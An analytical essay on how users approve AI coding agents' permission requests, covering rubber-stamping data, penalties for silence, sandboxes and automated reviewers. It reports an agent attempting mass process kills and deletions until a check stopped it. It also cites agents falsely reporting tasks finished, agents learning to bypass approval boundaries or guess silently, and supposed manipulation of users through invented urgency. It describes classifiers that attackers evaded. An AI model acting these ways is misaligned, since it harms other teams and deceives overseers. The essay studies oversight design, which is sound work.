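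OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to the cloud browser instead, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. The user's role in Watch Mode was like that of the driver of a partially automated car, whereas the cloud browser is closer to conditional automation. OpenAI's pages on Watch Mode give no figures on whether it made users more attentive, so its withdrawal doesn't show that it failed.

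### How often users approve, and how carefully

A request protects people only if the user examines it. Approving requests without examining them is called rubber-stamping, and several studies from 2026 suggest it is common.

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber reported that the figure was 93% in March. Even a careful user would approve nearly all requests, because most are harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. They also have more reasons to reject plans, which involve matters of taste.

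Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful.

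Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said the same. Reviewing the code doesn't reveal every action, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the finished program.

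Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful when approving agents' requests. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved actions without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action in the survey.

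Approval can also become easier to obtain over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The median time to reply rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests were piling up. Some of the extra approvals may have been justified by improvements in the agents' code, whose quality the study did not measure directly. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

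People may not notice when they stop checking. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) could describe lapses in their supervision afterwards but often had not recognised them at the time. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue and advise designers not to treat it as a lasting preference.

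### The case for an added cost

Making unanswered requests inconvenient could reduce the time that agents spend waiting. One user who replied to Thariq described leaving an agent on a project that should have taken it hours and returning to find that it had asked a question near the start. A user working on their own project has already lost those hours and has good reason to check sooner next time. If colleagues are waiting for the result, they lose time too, and the user may not give their lost time enough weight.

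Unanswered questions can also lead to errors that nobody sees. Suppose an agent on step 3 of 50 asks which of two databases to use, gets no reply and picks the wrong one. The remaining 47 steps may all depend on that choice, and the finished work can still look complete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. If the agent instead stopped the task and made the user read a summary before it resumed, the user would at least learn that it had reached a decision without them. This would work like a penalty default in contract law, which gives a party a reason to state what it wants.

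The third reason is harm to people other than the user, which is *S* in the supervisor model. Anthropic describes a case at its own offices in which Claude tried to end processes across about two thousand "pods", the units that run programs on a computing cluster. Claude also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped Claude. A user who cared only about their own task would have had too little reason to carefully read a request to approve these actions.

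Some people consider such harm without the threat of a penalty. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who lets an automated check approve actions on all his own code, but reviews each action himself when the work involves other teams.

AI agents could use the same kinds of penalties as cars. An agent could withdraw automatic approval for the rest of the day, or refuse to start another task until the user had dealt with the open requests. Claude Code already withdraws a similar convenience, though in response to what the agent tries to do rather than the user's silence. In its "auto mode", a classifier, a separate model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, replaces most permission requests. After the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

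All three arguments assume that a user who answers has also thought about the request.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a day, four of which would do harm if approved. If the user doesn't reply, the agent doesn't act. Users approve every harmless request they answer. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that a penalty for not replying gets more answers but makes users less careful.

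| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 60% | 95% |
| Harmful requests the user sees | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Share of those the user catches | 80% | 40% |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 0.48 | 2.28 |
| Harmless actions that stall | 14.4 | 1.8 |

The penalty lets 12.6 more harmless actions a day go ahead instead of stalling, but it also lets through 1.8 more harmful ones, or one for every seven harmless ones. It is worthwhile only if a harmful action does less damage than seven stalled ones. If the stalled actions are small edits that can wait until the afternoon and the harmful ones delete customers' records, the penalty does more harm than good.

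The penalty does badly partly because harmful requests that users ignored were already not carried out, so each additional answer adds a chance of a mistake. To keep the number of harmful actions at 0.48, users under the penalty would have to catch over 87% of the harmful requests they saw, a higher share than they caught without it.

The loss of scrutiny matters more. If users still caught 80% under the penalty, only 0.76 harmful actions would go ahead. At that rate, many companies might accept the penalty, since it would allow only one extra harmful action for every 45 extra harmless ones.

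The result changes if the agent treats silence as permission. Without a penalty, 1.6 harmful requests go ahead unseen and 0.48 with the user's approval, for a total of 2.08. The penalty raises the total to 2.48, though it would now reduce harm if users caught just over half of the harmful requests they saw. A designer could do better by treating silence as refusal, which cuts the total to 0.48 without a penalty but stalls 14.4 harmless actions.

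The drop from 80% to 40% is a guess. None of the studies of approval tested a penalty for silence, so it is unknown how much one would reduce scrutiny. Some reduction is plausible, because the user has to answer 38 requests instead of 24, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated. Overall, the testers caught 13.6%, far below both figures in the example. At that rate, about 2.1 harmful actions would go ahead without the penalty and 3.3 with it, even if the penalty didn't make users less careful.

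A thoughtless answer therefore does more damage with an AI agent than in a car. A driver who nudges the steering wheel without looking up silences an alert and the car goes on as before, but when a user clicks "approve" without reading, the agent carries out the action.

### Many agents and easy exits

One person may supervise several agents at once. Kai usually has three or four sessions running in parallel. If four agents each made 40 requests in an eight-hour day, their user would get one every three minutes on average. The user may leave a request unanswered only because they are busy with another, and a penalty would give them a reason to rush both.

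People who don't reply to an agent's requests can still be supervising it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. A penalty for not replying would not take any of this oversight into account.

A defender of penalties can reply that users choose how many agents to start, just as a tired driver chooses whether to set out. If every ignored request led to a penalty, people would consider how much supervision they were taking on before launching a fourth agent. This is a fair point about requests that users can foresee, but it is weaker when an agent stops unexpectedly. Companies also sell these products partly on the promise that users can leave. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described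 it as a drawback of the old permission system that users could not start a large task and walk away.

Users can also escape a penalty more easily than drivers can. A driver who resents Tesla's suspensions has to buy another car or steer by hand, but a developer can turn off permission requests in a few seconds. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses these requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

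Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report similar habits at OpenAI. Frequent requests pushed people to give Codex full access or to write very broad exceptions. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking.

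A penalty for not answering requests would therefore fall only on the people who had kept them switched on.

Employers can prevent some of these workarounds. Anthropic lets administrators lock the permission mode for a whole organisation, and regulators could in principle impose the same rule on every product, as the UN regulations do for cars. It may also be fine for users to stop approving commands themselves if they switch to a good automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped six that it had allowed.

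Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so this comparison is less conclusive than the experiment. But both results suggest that human answers are less useful than an automated check that requires none, which weakens the case for making unanswered requests inconvenient.

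### What the agent learns from silence

Making unanswered requests inconvenient could also change the agent's behaviour. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks. Trębacz and colleagues write that this creates pressure for an agent to treat an approval boundary "as just another obstacle to overcome". If an unanswered request ends the task, an agent that asks risks losing the reward, so it may learn to guess instead.

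Suppose that in training a finished task scores 1, an abandoned one 0, and a paused one 0.5, because users later resume some paused tasks. If users answer 60% of requests, every answer leads to a finished task, and unanswered requests pause the task, asking scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 on average. An agent trained to maximise its score would ask unless it had more than an 80% chance of guessing well enough to finish the task. If an unanswered request instead ends the task and users still answer 60% of requests, asking scores only 0.6, so the agent guesses more often. But if the threat of losing the task gets users to answer 95% of requests, asking scores 0.95, and the agent asks more often than when tasks paused.

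So the worry depends on how users react. Added inconvenience encourages the agent to ask if it changes users' behaviour, but teaches the agent not to ask if they ignore it. However, the agent learns from the users in its training, who may be simulated. If those users always reply, the agent never learns that asking is risky, and if they seldom reply, it may learn not to ask even people who would have answered.

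Developers can take part of the decision away from the agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, an environment that blocks most outside effects whatever the agent prefers. To act outside it, the agent must request permission, and in Auto-review mode a separate agent decides. OpenAI separated the two roles because the reviewer has no task to finish. Developers could also leave unanswered requests out of the training score, so that the penalty would affect only the user.

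A sandbox can force an agent to request permission, but not to ask what its user meant. Only the agent can judge whether an instruction is ambiguous. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted agents to pause when an instruction was ambiguous. Added inconvenience could do the most damage here, because an agent that guesses without saying so leaves no record of the question it should have asked.

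### Pressure on the user

An agent writes its own messages, unlike a car, which plays a fixed chime. If its training rewards getting replies, the agent could learn to exaggerate urgency, make the user feel guilty or phrase a request so that "yes" is the easiest answer. Each of these tactics might raise the response rate while making the answers worse.

An agent can still mention consequences. "I will stop before the upload unless you choose a folder" is useful if it is true, because the user can plan around it, but inventing a deadline is manipulation. A company can make it easier to keep such warnings truthful by having an ordinary program impose the consequence and display a fixed message, so that the agent controls neither. Tesla's count of remaining strikeouts works this way.

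Adding inconvenience also fits poorly with the agent's role. Users give the instructions, and an agent that penalizes them for going to lunch reverses that relationship. Unlike a driver, who has a duty to other people on the road, someone whose agent is compiling a report usually owes nobody an immediate reply. If the only loss is the user's own time, the agent should defer to how they want to spend it.

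The objection is weaker where others could be harmed, because the user's wishes are then not the only ones that count. A hospital could reasonably require staff to stay available while an agent changes patients' records, and could stop the agent if they leave. The objection is also weaker where the user has agreed to the inconvenience beforehand. People objected to Claude Code's automatic continuation partly because Anthropic had changed what their silence meant without telling them. Users could fairly make the same complaint about a penalty they discovered only after missing a question.

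### Other ways to get a considered answer

So far, companies have mainly tried to make agents ask for permission less often. Sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). OpenAI goes further with Auto-review, which sends the remaining requests to an automated reviewer instead of the user. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer handled the other 720, which would otherwise have interrupted someone. It approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

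In the worked example, suppose an automated filter clears 30 of the 36 harmless requests and passes the other six to the user, along with all four harmful ones. The user now sees ten requests a day, answers 90% of them and catches 80% of the harmful ones. Each day, about 0.7 harmful actions go ahead and 0.6 harmless ones stall. Compared with the original design, the filter frees about 57 harmless actions for each extra harmful one that goes ahead, whereas the penalty freed only seven.

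The calculation assumes that the filter never clears a harmful request, but real filters sometimes do. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and the classifier missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users who rarely get a request may also be out of practice when an important one arrives, like the drivers in Munich whose car had worked perfectly until it reached the barrier.

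Making the remaining requests clearer would help. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the 290 file incidents. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the script contains. A better request would describe the effect, such as which files the agent will delete and whether the user can recover them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but the comparisons also give them something concrete to check.

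Batching reduces interruptions by collecting several requests into one. Claude Code can put up to four questions in a single dialog, and a plan is in effect a batch of decisions made by the user before the work begins. Batching at the end lets mistakes accumulate first. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

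Rules set in advance are not a dependable substitute. In another experiment they describe, Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or letting a model decide. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

Requests that the first person doesn't answer can go to a second. If the 40% of requests that go unanswered in the example went to a colleague who was equally responsive and careful, 5.8 harmless actions would stall instead of 14.4, and about 0.67 harmful ones would go ahead instead of 0.48. That is one extra harmful action for every 45 harmless ones freed, the same rate as under a penalty that did not make reviewers less careful. However, the colleague may know less about the task and has other work to do. Yu and colleagues suggest having a second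 person inspect a reviewer's decisions after a long unbroken run of approvals, and rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too many of an agent's submissions.

Companies could also test the answers by occasionally replacing a real request with one that looks dangerous but does nothing if approved, a method suggested by Anthropic's experiment. A user who approved it would learn of the mistake at once, which matters if people don't notice their own lapses. The company could then impose a small inconvenience, such as requiring the user to justify each of the next ten approvals. This would give users who click through everything a reason to slow down, without penalizing those who had stepped away from their desks.

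Such tests would annoy careful users, and if most people perform like Anthropic's testers, nearly everyone would fail their first test. The planted requests would also have to resemble real ones, because users who learned to recognise them could pass every test and approve everything else unread.
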